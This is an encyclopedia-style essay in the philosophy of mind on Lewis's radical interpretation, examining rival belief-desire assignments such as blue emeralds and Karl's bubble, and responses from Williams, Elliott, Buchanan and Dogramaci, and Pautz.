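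Lewis concluded that an interpreter can turn any reasonable assignment into a perverse one that fits equally well. On such an assignment, the agent might expect the unobserved parts of the world to break every pattern she has observed, or want them to be horrible. In Schwarz's example from *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, the interpreter picks from each group of worlds one where all the emeralds the agent never observes are blue, and gives it the group's total credence and average value. The agent is then certain that unobserved emeralds are blue, although every emerald she has seen was green. The same method could make her certain that they are red or purple.

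Lewis inferred that fit with evidence and behaviour is only part of what makes an assignment correct, and that the attitudes it assigns must also be reasonable ones to have. He did not infer that people's beliefs really are this indeterminate.

### The bubble puzzle

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, gives a more vivid version of Lewis's sketch. Karl sees a pile of banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw, and he hits the near end so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes he lives in an ordinary world where hitting the seesaw will make him rich. On a rival explanation, he believes that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and he wants to be rich in a world like that. He doesn't care whether he would be rich or poor in an ordinary world, because he is almost sure he isn't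 in one. On either explanation, he has a reason to hit the seesaw.

To generalise this, Williams defines Karl's *bubble* as the part of the world that fixes what evidence he receives and what he does over his whole life. Every ordinary world has a twin that duplicates the bubble and contains nothing outside it. The two worlds belong to the same group, so an interpreter can move all of Karl's credence from ordinary worlds to their twins and move the values with it. Under this interpretation, Karl believes that nothing exists beyond what he can perceive and affect.

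He would still lead a normal life. He would book a flight to a city he had never visited, because the bubble includes every place he will go. He would even send money for famine relief abroad. He thinks nobody is there to receive it, but he values an empty world in which he has given as much as he would, on the ordinary assignment, value a world in which his gift feeds people.

The size of the bubble depends on what counts as evidence and action. If Karl's evidence is limited to his own sensations and his actions to inner acts of will, the bubble contains only his mind. If he sees the stars themselves and his actions include an avalanche he starts, the bubble is enormous but still has an edge. A more generous account of perception therefore enlarges the bubble without solving the problem.

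If fit were all that mattered, there would be no fact about whether Karl has beliefs about the early universe or only about a bubble that looks as if it had such a past. In an interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Williams lists three ways to respond. Philosophers can look for a missing constraint on assignments, which was Williams's first instinct. They can accept that beliefs are much less determinate than they seem. Or they can change their view of the world the beliefs are about. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, who thought that ordinary objects consist of ideas, could take the third way. If there is nothing beyond experiences and acts of will, two worlds that agree on those cannot differ at all, so no group contains more than one world. This solves the puzzle only for someone willing to give up a world that exists independently of experience.

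### Permuting contents

Lewis's method was simpler than the one that gave the values 7, 7 and 5. He swapped worlds within a group, so that each world took on another's credence and value. In the planets example, the credences become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the values become 9, 6 and 3. The average is still 7, because the same terms are added in a different order. The cook now thinks a lifeless universe is most likely and likes it best.

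This permutation is harder to rule out than the other rival. So far the interpreter has treated the cook's beliefs and desires as a single package. Lewis often spoke of beliefs and desires as separate states, though Elliott notes that he elsewhere took the whole system as his unit. If they are separate, the interpreter can ask what would happen if the cook kept her beliefs but had different desires. The first credences with the second values give the group an average of 6, and the second credences with the first values give 4.5. The two sets of credences are therefore not interchangeable, and in some combinations they might lead to different choices.

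Elliott reports a general result for finitely many worlds: two sets of credences give different averages when combined with some values, unless one merely rearranges the other within the groups. A consistent permutation passes this test because the interpreter rearranges every possible set of credences and every possible set of values in the same way, so the cook's beliefs combined with anybody's desires give the same average as before. Even the rival with values 7, 7 and 5 may survive, since a difference in expected utility doesn't always change which option is best.

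Some permutations are harmless. Schwarz discusses an argument by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that involves two worlds differing only in that Alice and Bob have traded all their qualities. An interpreter can swap these worlds too, provided that none of the agent's possible acts depends on which person is which. But Schwarz thinks there is a useful notion of belief on which people's beliefs don't distinguish such worlds, so on that notion the swap changes nothing. Swapping the emerald worlds does change something, because expecting green emeralds and expecting blue ones are different beliefs.

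### Opinions about remote matters

The argument works only if people have attitudes about matters that their evidence and behaviour leave open. A very simple creature might have no such attitudes, but people have views about dinosaurs, distant galaxies and what will happen after they die.

An opponent could count more things as actions, so that an agent's choices would reveal her beliefs about such matters. Suppose the agent can take a gamble that is certain to turn out well if unobserved emeralds are green and badly if they are blue. Her preference between this gamble and the reverse one would show which colour she thinks more likely. Schwarz finds it unrealistic to assume, as Savage did, that all such gambles exist, but he suspects that few further constraints would be needed for an agent's bets to reveal such beliefs.

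Ordinary bets don't seem to rule out rival assignments. A bookmaker pays out on somebody's report about the emeralds, and the bettor could receive the same report and the same money even if the report were false. Williams considers a more extreme case, in which God offers Karl a choice between making a proposition true and making it false. Even then, Karl's immediate action is to indicate his choice to God, which he could also do in a world where God ignored him.

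### Changing values and new evidence

Lewis also assumed that basic values never change, one of the simplifications he called "dire". Elliott points out that random changes would make behaviour a poorer guide to an agent's values and so allow more rivals. But if values changed in a regular way that depended on beliefs, two assignments that agreed at first could later diverge.

In Elliott's example, people who are confident they are in a loving relationship gradually come to care more about their partner's welfare, while other people do not. A sensible assignment has Karl growing more confident that he is in such a relationship as he spends more time with his partner, while a perverse one has him growing less confident. Both explain what he does in the first week, but only the sensible one predicts that he will make bigger and bigger sacrifices. Elliott doubts that people's values change in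 regular enough ways to eliminate all the rival assignments. A law like the one in the example also refers to what a belief is about, in this case love, so an interpreter who relies on it is already requiring more than coherence.

Relaxing the other idealisations does not help the interpreter either. People can surely have vague or incoherent credences, and allowing for these gives her more assignments to choose among.

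Considering what Karl would have done after other evidence does not rule out the rival assignments. Elliott thinks a common version of Lewis's theory leaves too much out. It scores an assignment separately on how well Karl's beliefs match the evidence he has received and on how well his attitudes explain what he actually does, so it ignores what he would have done after other evidence. Lewis's 1983 principle of fit takes this into account. It also connects the assignments for different times by requiring that, after new evidence, Karl has his old credences conditionalised on that evidence and the same basic values. The rival assignments satisfy this stronger principle too.

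For example, we can't rule out the bubble assignment by imagining that Karl boards a spacecraft to see what is out there. On that assignment, he expects to find stars and planets on the way, because his bubble includes them in worlds where he makes the trip. He would be no more surprised by what he saw than anyone else.

People may also learn things without becoming certain of them. A glimpse in poor light might raise Karl's credence that there is a dagger in front of him to 0.9. Jeffrey's rule averages the credences Karl would have if he were certain there was a dagger and if he were certain there was not, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Williams shows that the rival assignments still match, because they match in each of the cases being averaged. They would differ only if some experience acted directly on Karl's credence that the universe is empty outside his bubble. A friend's testimony could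 do this only if it changed that credence without going through a belief about what the friend said, and Williams thinks such a theory of learning would be hard to defend.

### Causal decision theory

A more serious objection concerns the rule for choosing. Jeffrey's rule weights outcomes by how likely they are given the act. Lewis himself preferred *causal decision theory*, which weights them by the agent's credences about background conditions that her act cannot influence. Williams shows that, under this theory, swapping two worlds in a group can change an act's expected utility. In Williams's example, about announcing a tax, the swap lowers the expected utility but doesn't change the agent's choice. Changing the story slightly makes the choice change too.

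A donor can give money to a charity or keep it, and she will never learn whether the charity is honest or crooked. Each cell of the table shows her credence in a world, followed by that world's value to her.

| | Original | Swap the two giving worlds | Swap honest and crooked throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, gives | 0.49, 10 | 0.01, −100 | 0.01, −100 |
| Honest, keeps | 0.49, 0 | 0.49, 0 | 0.01, 0 |
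| Crooked, gives | 0.01, −100 | 0.49, 10 | 0.49, 10 |
| Crooked, keeps | 0.01, 0 | 0.01, 0 | 0.49, 0 |
| Causal expected utility of giving | 7.8 | −45 | 7.8 |

Keeping the money is always worth 0. Her original credence that the charity is honest is 0.98, so giving is worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8. After the first swap, that credence falls to 0.5, and giving is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10 = −45. She would now keep the money, so the new assignment no longer fits. Under Jeffrey's rule, giving would still have been worth 7.8.

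Lewis's argument as he stated it therefore fails under the decision theory he accepted. Schwarz guessed that it could be adapted, and Williams explains how. The interpreter has to swap the two background conditions for every act at once, as in the last column. The donor is then almost sure that the charity is crooked, and she likes giving to crooked charities, but her choices are the same as they were originally. This is again a permutation of contents, so the simplest kind of rival assignment is still possible after both the change of decision theory and the separation of beliefs from desires.

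### Why finer data do not help

None of these changes affects the agent's credence in a whole group or, under Jeffrey's rule, the group's average value. For example, the cook keeps her credences that the next jar will smell musty and that she will put it back. But this does not show that evidence and action settle even these attitudes, or that describing the evidence and actions more finely would settle the rest by splitting the groups until each contained a single world.

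Elliott warns against this conclusion. The argument shows that evidence and action fix *at most* the attitudes about whole groups, and they may not fix even those. As the last section explained, no sequence of sights and sounds removes an agent's favourite option without changing her beliefs in other ways. Her behaviour also doesn't show whether she preferred what she did or was indifferent between that and something else. Her choices on Monday and Tuesday show what she liked best on each day, but not how Monday's options compare with Tuesday's.

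Elliott then imagines the most fine-grained data possible. Suppose any proposition could be the cook's evidence, and she could make any proposition true by choosing it. Each group would then contain one world. In the planets example, with the first set of values, she would choose the world with plenty of life. If she learned that it was not the actual world, she would choose the one with some life. Her choices would show how she ranks the three worlds but not what her credences are, because someone who can pick a world outright never has to weigh one possibility against another. Credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would fit her choices as well as credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

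## The view that reasonableness selects one assignment

Lewis hoped to exclude the blue emeralds and the bubble by adding constraints on which attitudes a person could reasonably have. A woman who has seen only green emeralds and is certain that all the others are blue may be coherent, but her belief is not a sensible response to her evidence. If that counts against assigning her the belief, the interpreter can choose the ordinary assignment instead.

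Davidson's principle of charity, on which the interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly right about her surroundings, is a simple constraint of this kind. It gives the wrong result when circumstances have misled the speaker. Suppose that every clock in Karl's town runs an hour slow. At noon, an interpreter who assumes Karl is right will say that he believes it is noon, although anyone who had lived among those clocks would believe it was eleven. Lewis's principles of *humanity* favour the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived Karl's life, even when those beliefs are mistaken. On Elliott's account of the 1974 version, Karl and his interpreter share a set of basic values and a method of learning that would lead each of them, given their own experiences, to roughly the beliefs they have.

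### Limits on what people believe and want

Lewis later described three limits. The first applies to basic desires, the things a person wants for their own sake. Tastes differ, but in a passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis borrowed an example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe and wrote that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". Wanting mud to make a pot or soothe a sting is easy to understand, so the limit applies only to someone who wants it for no further purpose. The second limit applies to the hypotheses a person finds credible before she has any evidence, and so to what she will readily believe when their predictions come true. The third applies to the contents of beliefs and desires, and counts against very artificial ones.

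The limit on credible hypotheses rules out most of the perverse assignments discussed so far. The cook who takes a musty smell as a sign of good sage must have started with an odd view of what smells indicate. Karl could believe that the world ends a few hundred miles away only if he gave that hypothesis a high credence from the start, because nothing he has seen supports it over the ordinary view.

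Elliott uses the same limit against the *option-fatalist*, a character Williams invented. This agent is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she in fact does. Her behaviour can never count against this assignment, because the only option she thinks she has is trivially the best one. But nobody who began with sensible opinions and lived an ordinary life would come to believe this about herself, so an interpreter can reject the assignment.

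These limits are only presumptions. On Elliott's reading, fit with evidence and behaviour comes first, and humanity mainly breaks ties between assignments that fit equally well. If Karl regularly walks past fresh bread to reach a saucer of mud, and never uses the mud for another purpose, the interpreter may have to accept that he craves the mud.

Some ties still remain, because Lewis's limits work much better for excluding perverse rivals than for deciding between reasonable ones. In the example of life on remote planets, the cook under the permuted rival thinks a lifeless universe is most likely and likes it best. Sensible people disagree about how common life is, and a taste for an empty universe is unusual but intelligible.

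### Green and grue

Lewis needed an account of similarity to say which hypotheses are credible before any evidence. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had shown why with the invented word *grue*. On one common definition, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, say 2100, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue. A woman who expects other emeralds to resemble these might expect them to be green or to be grue. If she expects them to be grue, she thinks that any emeralds nobody observes before 2100 are blue. An interpreter cannot choose between these assignments by requiring that she expect past patterns to continue, because she does so on both.

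Lewis replied that some properties are more *natural* than others. In *Reduction of Mind*, he describes a perfectly natural property as one whose instances share exactly some aspect of their intrinsic nature, and he thinks mass and charge are probably examples. At the other extreme is the property of being a club or a tub or a pub, which things can have in unrelated ways. Being green is not perfectly natural, but it is much more natural than being grue. An interpreter should therefore presume that people have beliefs about green things rather than grue things.

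According to *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Lewis introduced naturalness only in 1983, although most of his main ideas were present in outline from his earliest work. The idea commits him to a substantial claim, that naturalness is an objective feature of properties and does not depend on anyone's vocabulary. He needs this claim because the simplicity of a definition depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Goodman had pointed out that someone who grew up with "grue" and a companion word, "bleen", would need to mention a date to define "green".

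Lewis applied the idea to a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. *Quaddition* gives the same results as addition for small numbers, but always gives 5 if any of the numbers exceeds some large bound. If a pupil has never worked with numbers that large, her answers fit an intention to "quadd" just as well as an intention to add. Lewis held that she intends to add, because adding is the more natural thing to do. She could come to intend quaddition, but that would take special effort.

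Elliott thinks commentators have made too much of naturalness, which for Lewis was only one consideration among several. He compares the principles of humanity as a whole to the choice of a unit and a zero for temperature, which settles what the relations between temperatures leave open. This comparison invites the same objection as Davidson's comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the principles only settle a convention, the green and blue assignments would seem to be two notations for one state of mind. Lewis can reply that the principles are part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. On his account, everyday psychology defines these words, and it includes presumptions about what people find plausible or worth wanting. This explains why anyone using our concept of belief should choose the green assignment, but it does not show that people whose concept lacked those presumptions would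 be mistaken.

### Sally and the tomato

Williams (2021) gives reasonableness a larger role. *Reply to Critics* defends the theory of his book *The Metaphysics of Representation*, on which the correct assignment is the one that makes the agent most rational, given her evidence and her dispositions to act. For Williams, an agent is more rational the better she responds to reasons, so rationality requires more than coherence.

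Pautz (2021), in *Book Symposium*, illustrates the theory with Sally, an early human without language who sees a ripe tomato and picks it to eat. A perverse interpreter could say that Sally believes there is a chunk of mud in front of her and wants to eat mud. This interpretation is coherent and explains her reaching out just as well. But Williams takes the content of her perception as settled before interpretation begins, and she perceives something red and round. This gives her a reason to believe a tomato is there and no reason to believe it is mud. She responds better to her reasons if she believes it is a tomato and wants to eat a tomato, so on Williams's theory that is what she believes and wants.

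A subtler kind of twist leaves the truth of every belief unchanged. Suppose an interpreter takes Sally's idea of any object to be about the place one metre to its left, and her idea of redness to be about having something red one metre to the right. Her apparent thought that the tomato is red becomes the thought that the place one metre to the tomato's left has something red one metre to its right. This is true exactly when the tomato is red. The interpreter can treat all her ideas in the same way, and the twists will always cancel out.

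Williams excludes such contents because they explain nothing. Suppose Sally has eaten several sweet red tomatoes and comes to believe that red tomatoes are sweet because they are ripe. This is a good explanation of what she has tasted. On the twisted assignment, her explanation is that certain places have something ripe one metre to their right, but having a ripe neighbour does not cause anything. Williams calls properties like this "impotent". An assignment that uses them has Sally explaining her observations badly, so it makes her less reasonable than the ordinary assignment does.

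The philosopher Imogen Dickie objected that this works only if the property an agent is thinking about really explains what she observes. In her example, Sally sees some red balls turn upwards in flight and concludes that all red balls do so. In fact a demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet on a whim. Redness explains nothing here, so it seems to have no advantage over its twisted counterpart, yet Sally is surely thinking about red balls. Williams replies that a good explanation need not be true, and that Sally is justified in believing hers because it is the best explanation of her data. He accepts that he must then hold that redness remains the right sort of property for explanations even in a world where it explains nothing, which Dickie could deny.

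Pautz observes that Williams offers no master argument that rationality determines content, so the theory depends on giving the right results in cases like these, and other standards may give the same results. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, contrasts Williams with Timothy Williamson, who holds that the correct assignment is the one that gives an agent the most knowledge. Siantonas prefers the assignment that gives her the best dispositions to acquire knowledge. If one assignment has a traveller trusting the station's timetable boards and another has him trusting what he overhears from the staff, Siantonas favours the first, even if the boards are sometimes wrong and the staff sometimes right. All three standards seem to favour the tomato over the mud, so Sally's case cannot show which of them is correct.

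### People who reason badly

Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, doubts that this rich kind of rationality helps determine what anyone believes or wants. We can easily imagine a completely amoral person, and interpret one when we meet one. Someone who reasons against induction is only slightly harder to imagine. She might grow more afraid of bread each time it nourishes her and more trusting of a berry each time it makes her ill, which is odd behaviour but follows a clear pattern.

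It is much harder to imagine someone who violates the simplest rules of deduction. She would believe that it is raining and that the road is wet if it is raining, yet regularly conclude that the road is dry. Someone who regularly does what she thinks will frustrate her own aims is equally hard to imagine. Chalmers infers that deduction and means-end reasoning matter far more to our thinking about agents than induction or morality, though he grants that this needs more argument. He also thinks that the content of perception could rule out the rival assignments without an appeal to reasonableness.

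Williams answers Chalmers at length about perception but does not discuss these agents. Lewis has a reply, because he puts fit before humanity. The woman who fears bread shows it in what she does, and this overrides the presumption that she learns from experience as other people do. By contrast, the assignment with blue emeralds describes someone who reasons against induction only about things that never affect her experience or behaviour, and Chalmers's examples give no reason to think that anyone could be like that. But the examples do count against any theory on which an agent must be reasonable to have beliefs.

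### Two Karls and one emerald

In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that rationality fails to determine people's attitudes whether its demands are strict or lenient. They attribute to Lewis, Williams and Pautz the thesis that an assignment is correct because it does best at making Karl's beliefs rational given the evidence of his senses, and at making his attitudes and actions rational given how he is disposed to act. None of the three explains how to combine these two criteria. Buchanan and Dogramaci do not object to this omission, and they allow that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate when neither of two assignments does better on both.

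Their dilemma concerns evidential uniqueness. In the version they use, there is exactly one rational credence in each proposition for a given person with given evidence. A stronger version adds that this credence is the same for everyone with that evidence. The stronger version implies the weaker one, so an objection to the weaker applies to both. Permissivists reject uniqueness, and Buchanan and Dogramaci think most philosophers find permissivism more plausible at first sight. Williams seems to accept uniqueness.

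Suppose permissivism is true. Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry, and his evidence permits him either to believe that the next one will be green or to suspend judgement. Buchanan and Dogramaci assume that whatever is permissible for Karl is also possible for him. So there could be a bold Karl who believes that the next emerald will be green, and a cautious Karl with the same evidence who suspends judgement. An assignment that left it indeterminate whether Karl has the belief would describe neither of them.

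Since the two Karls have the same evidence, the thesis implies that they must differ in how they are disposed to act. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that they need not. Both Karls go looking for the emerald. Bold Karl goes because he loves green emeralds and expects to find one. Cautious Karl goes partly because he loves blue emeralds and thinks this one might be blue. They could even have the same desires, each loving both colours, as long as different desires move them to act.

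A second argument does not depend on this example. Practical rationality requires only that Karl's beliefs, desires and actions fit together. Whatever he does, and whichever permitted beliefs he has, some set of desires will make his actions rational. Buchanan and Dogramaci add that the same is true of credences. If the evidence permits Karl to be either very confident or fairly confident, an interpreter can find utilities that make his actions rational at either level of confidence.

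The first argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose that bold Karl has credence 0.9 that the next emerald will be green, that cautious Karl has credence 0.6, and that each thinks it will otherwise be blue. A trader comes to the quarry and, by dealing with other people in front of them, makes his terms clear. He gives one loaf if the next emerald is green, and he takes two if it is blue. If a loaf is worth 1 to each Karl, the deal is worth:

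- to bold Karl: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7
- to cautious Karl: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

So bold Karl would accept and cautious Karl would refuse. Buchanan and Dogramaci do not let an interpreter consider what Karl would do if he believed that green emeralds were valuable, because the theory is supposed to explain his beliefs. But they let her consider what he would do if he saw an ice cream, even though seeing it would change some of his beliefs. Seeing the trader at work looks like the same kind of case, and on Elliott's reading Lewis relies on such facts about how Karl would respond to other evidence.

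The second argument still applies. An interpreter can give bold Karl a credence of only 0.6 if she also says that a loaf is worth 1.5 to him when the emerald is green and 0.25 when it is blue. The deal is then worth 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, as before. The same method worked for dinner in the garden. But on the new assignment, Karl wants bread six times as much when a stone he has never seen is green as when it is blue, for no reason. Buchanan and Dogramaci say that a follower of Lewis would need rules about how much a rational person must want green or blue gemstones, and they are right that no such rules are plausible. But an interpreter can reject this assignment by presuming only that the colour of an unseen stone does not change the value of bread.

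Buchanan and Dogramaci's argument is much harder to answer when nothing could ever reveal the difference between the two Karls. Suppose they disagree only about emeralds too deep for anyone to reach. Bold Karl thinks these emeralds are green, and cautious Karl suspends judgement. No trader could ever settle a bet on them. Both opinions are reasonable, and neither requires a strange desire. Speakers might say different things about these emeralds, but Buchanan and Dogramaci restrict their argument to attitudes a creature could have without language.

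### A Karl who makes no mistakes

If evidential uniqueness is true, Karl's evidence determines exactly which beliefs are rational for him, and an interpreter who tries to interpret him as being as rational as possible will attribute those beliefs to him. She can then look at what he does and attribute to him whatever desires his actions would best serve if those beliefs were true. He will turn out to be perfectly rational. Buchanan and Dogramaci call this result absurd because it leaves no gap between the attitudes that are rational for Karl and the ones he has.

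Suppose Karl knows a coin is fair and has just watched it land heads five times in a row. He trades two loaves for a ticket that will get him three if the next toss lands tails. The obvious explanation is that he thinks tails is due, which is a common mistake. But the rational credence in tails is 0.5, which makes the ticket worth only 1.5 loaves. The interpreter must therefore say that Karl has the rational credence and enjoys betting on tails enough to make up the other half loaf. She could explain any mistake about evidence as an unusual taste in the same way.

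The argument assumes that, for any rational beliefs and any actions, some set of rational desires would make the actions rational. If several sets do, it is indeterminate which desires Karl has, but he is perfectly rational whichever set he is assigned.

### Pain, morality and strange desires

A defender could argue that rationality limits desires more than this. Pautz holds that when Karl feels pain, it is rational for him to want it to stop. Buchanan and Dogramaci note that many philosophers would say a pain that nobody minds is impossible rather than irrational. They also argue that Pautz's proposal would not help much even if it were correct, because rational people could still differ in how strongly they want a pain to stop, and a creature that never felt pain would still have beliefs and desires. Karl's aversion to pain also has nothing to do with what he thinks about emeralds.

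Williams has suggested that a perfectly rational agent would have to be moral in certain ways. This requirement might stop an interpreter from making a cruel act rational by giving Karl a basic desire to be cruel. But as Buchanan and Dogramaci point out, morality does not bear on the colours of gemstones, and it does not bear on coin tosses either.

The remaining possibility is that some desires are irrational whatever else a person believes or does, as Lewis thought a craving for mud would be. Buchanan and Dogramaci doubt that there are any. If there are a few, an interpreter will rarely need to attribute them, and doing so would lower Karl's overall score only slightly. They argue that followers of Lewis must hold that a large range of desires is irrational in order to allow for ordinary human irrationality. Williams does not take a position on whether even the craving for mud is irrational.

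But Lewis's presumption against artificial contents already covers a large range of desires. A simple taste for tails does not explain why Karl would not have paid extra to back tails before the run of heads, or why he would pay extra to back heads after a run of tails. The interpreter has to say that he wants, for its own sake, to back whichever side has not come up lately. This is a little like Lewis's example of someone who wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants a life that lasts an even number of weeks. An interpreter can think Karl is much more likely to be mistaken about coins than to have such a basic desire, without thinking it irrational to prefer tails to heads or green to blue. She still needs some way to weigh a strange desire against an unjustified belief, and the thesis that Buchanan and Dogramaci attack does not provide one.

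### Near-enough rationality and typical roles

Elliott replies that Lewis never held this thesis. Lewis did write that a person's attitudes are, roughly, those that would best rationalise her behaviour given her evidence. But he also warned against rationalising people too much, and nobody could do that if more rationality were always better. He described two ways a person can fall short of ideal rationality. Her attitudes may depart from what everyday psychology leads us to expect, or they may fit it, because everyday psychology is about people who make mistakes. If its standards were those of ideal rationality, nobody could be irrational in the second way.

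On this reading, Lewis can accept the obvious explanation of Karl's ticket, which is that Karl thinks tails is due. People often expect a run of heads to end, and other people know this about them. An assignment that gives Karl this belief fits what people expect of one another better than one that gives him a rational credence and a peculiar taste. Evidential uniqueness therefore does not force Lewis to say that Karl is perfectly rational.

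However, a lower standard could make the problem of the two Karls worse, because more assignments will make Karl rational enough than will make him ideally rational. Lewis can avoid this if everyday psychology includes definite expectations about which mistakes people make. It probably does for gamblers and people in a hurry, but Elliott reports that Lewis thought it was imprecise and of little use in unusual cases.

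Elliott's other main point is that Lewis identified Karl's attitudes by the typical roles of inner states in creatures of his kind. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gives the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain state of its hardware counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. In a defective 58C, the same state might do something else, and if we looked only at that machine, we would have no reason to say it was storing the number. Lewis thinks it is storing the number, because that is what the state is for in any 58C.

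Lewis also allows for human exceptions, such as a paralysed man who has a rich mental life but no dispositions to behave, a determined deceiver who always acts as if his attitudes were different, and even a madman whose mental states have the wrong causes and effects. But he thinks such stories stop making sense at some point, because a state that habitually failed to do what beliefs do would no longer count as a belief.

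This lets Lewis explain how the two Karls can disagree about the next emerald in the quarry although they have the same evidence and the same dispositions to act. Bold Karl may be in a brain state that usually makes people bet on green, and cautious Karl in one that usually makes people hesitate, even if some peculiarity of these two men leads them to act alike.

Appealing to typical roles does not give Lewis an answer about the emeralds that nobody can reach. If the two brain states have the same causes and effects in everyone, they have the same typical role, so that role cannot make one state bold and the other cautious. Lewis would have to say that people's beliefs about these emeralds are indeterminate. Buchanan and Dogramaci would object that the two Karls are distinct possibilities, but this is harder to be sure of when the difference could never show up in anyone.

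Lewis's answer also depends on which creatures belong to Karl's kind. Lewis admits that this may be unclear, and that human brains might differ so much that the kind contains only Karl and other versions of him that might have existed. If so, other people's brains could not determine what Karl believes, and the two Karls would again have to differ in how they would respond to some course of evidence.

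Buchanan and Dogramaci conclude that rationality and attitudes are connected only contingently. On their view, a person can have certain beliefs and desires even though far more rational ones would fit her evidence and actions. They think that physical facts of some kind determine her attitudes, and that people learn to recognise attitudes through introspection and by simulating one another's minds. Lewis could accept that a particular person could be much less rational than the most rational assignment that fits her evidence and actions would make her, but not that a whole population could be, generation after generation, because its inner states would then lack the typical roles of beliefs and desires.

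### Inner sentences and remaining mistakes

Williams cannot give all of Lewis's replies, because he does say that the correct assignment is the one that makes the agent most rational. But he compares only assignments that fit the agent's inner structure. If she thinks in something like an inner language, the interpreter must give each inner word the same meaning wherever it occurs.

This is enough to answer the argument about the two Karls. Bold Karl may have an inner sentence that functions as a belief and that, on the best assignment, means that the next emerald will be green. Cautious Karl may lack this sentence even though he is disposed to act in exactly the same ways. Williams already accepts that creatures with the same dispositions can differ in what they believe. His example is Blockhead, a machine that behaves just like a person by looking up each response in an enormous table.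 Buchanan and Dogramaci have a good argument against the view that evidence, action and rationality alone determine attitudes, but Williams also relies on inner structure. This reply is less available to Pautz, who thinks that beliefs do not depend on hidden facts about a person's inner workings.

Inner sentences also limit how rational an interpreter can make someone out to be. She cannot explain Karl's ticket by his taste for backing whichever side has not come up lately unless he has an inner sentence that could express that taste. If he accepts both an inner sentence and another that works as its denial in the rest of his thinking, she can remove the contradiction only by reinterpreting words he uses in many other thoughts. So Williams does not have to say Karl is perfectly rational.

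Even within these limits, Williams must choose the assignment that makes an agent most rational, and this will sometimes remove a mistake that she really made. For example, if the kindly cook's inner states allow it, his rule will assign her a slightly higher utility for an improved stew, so that pouring the musty sage no longer counts as a mistake.

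## The view that perception, consciousness or inner structure fixes the rest

An interpreter must know what an agent's evidence and actions are before he can interpret her as rational in light of them. In an example from Pautz, an enemy throws a rock at Sally and she jumps out of its way. A perverse interpreter could say that Sally thinks the rock is flying away from her, wants it to hit her, and expects that jumping will magically turn it round. Her seeing the rock coming counts against this interpretation, but seeing is itself a state with content. If the interpreter may choose that content too, he can say that the rock looks to Sally as if it is flying away.

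Some philosophers therefore hold that certain contents must be settled before interpretation begins. Williams calls this *source intentionality* and finds it in perception and action. The strategy is old, since Ramsey's method, as Chalmers points out, took an agent's preferences for granted.

### What perceptions are for

Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, a short summary of his book, begins with a thermostat containing a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms. The thermostat works properly only if each amount of bend results from a particular range of room temperatures. The function of each bend is therefore to be produced by its range, and Williams concludes that the bend represents that range. If someone holds a match to the strip, the bend misrepresents the room's temperature.

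Williams takes his account of perception from Karen Neander. Natural selection has given functions to the parts of animals, including their inner states. When Sally looks at a tomato, she is in a state whose function is to be caused by round things that reflect red light, so she perceives something red and round. In action, a state represents a movement of her hand if its function is to cause that movement. When the rock approaches, her visual state has the function of being caused by things coming towards her. This gives her a reason to believe that something is coming, and the perverse interpreter has to say that she ignores that reason.

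Functions of this simple kind do not determine what people believe. In Williams's example, Sally has good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but it falls down. Her belief was false although nothing in her had malfunctioned, so the belief cannot simply have the function of being produced by the fact it represents. Some philosophers hope that a subtler account of functions will cover belief and desire. Williams instead uses functions to explain perception and action, and rationality to explain the states in between.

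### What experiences are like

On this account, what Sally perceives depends on her history. Suppose an exact duplicate of her formed by chance in a universe with no other living things. The duplicate's inner states would have no history of selection, so they would have no functions and would represent nothing.

Pautz argues that Williams leaves out a kind of content that the duplicate would share. When Sally looks at the tomato, it looks to her as if something reddish and round is there, and this content is inseparable from what her experience is like. Pautz also thinks that psychophysics and neuroscience provide overwhelming evidence that what an experience is like depends only on the subject's internal state. If so, the duplicate's tomato-like experience has the same content as Sally's and gives the duplicate the same reason to believe that something round is there.

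Pautz therefore includes conscious experience among the fixed points. His view is a version of the one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes, on which consciousness gives rise to some mental content and all other content derives at least partly from that content. On his view, it is not a coincidence that people want pain to stop, because the correct assignment tends to respect the reasons their experiences give them. The view also counts against saying that Sally wants the rock to hit her.

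Williams replies that the duplicate's experience has no content and gives her no reasons. He holds that reasons for belief arise only in a system whose function is to produce true beliefs, and her brain has no function. He admits that it takes effort not to think of her experience as representing something. But it also takes effort not to think that red things are *supposed* to trigger it, and on his theory both thoughts are the same mistake, because nothing selected her experience to respond to red things.

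The reply is consistent, but Williams concedes that he has no theory of what experiences are like. Pautz grants that nobody has defined internally determined content in the non-mental terms that radical interpretation requires. He suggests that brain states might ground such content even if no definition is possible.

The two also disagree about how far an agent's thoughts can go beyond her experience. Pautz imagines that Sally, who has no language, has a hidden mechanism that makes her scratch her head whenever exactly 1,920,762,973 grains of sand are in front of her. An interpreter could explain this by saying that she believes there are exactly that many. But to her it just looks like a lot of sand, so Pautz says she has no reason for the precise belief and does not hold it. He thinks nothing that a human without language could do or ordinarily experience would give them such a belief.

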